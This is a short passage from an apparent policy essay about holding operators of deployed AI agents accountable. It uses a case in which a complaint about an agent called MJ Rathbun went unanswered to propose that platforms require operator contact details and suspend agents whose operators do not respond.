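Shambaugh needed a way to contact MJ Rathbun's operator. Labelling the account as AI would not have been enough, because the agent's website already said it was an OpenClaw agent. A platform could require a working contact address for each agent's operator, forward complaints to it and keep the operator's name private unless a court ordered otherwise. It could also suspend the agent if nobody replied within a day. An operator could still ignore the first complaint, as MJ Rathbun's did, but could not then leave the agent running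 on that platform for another six days.
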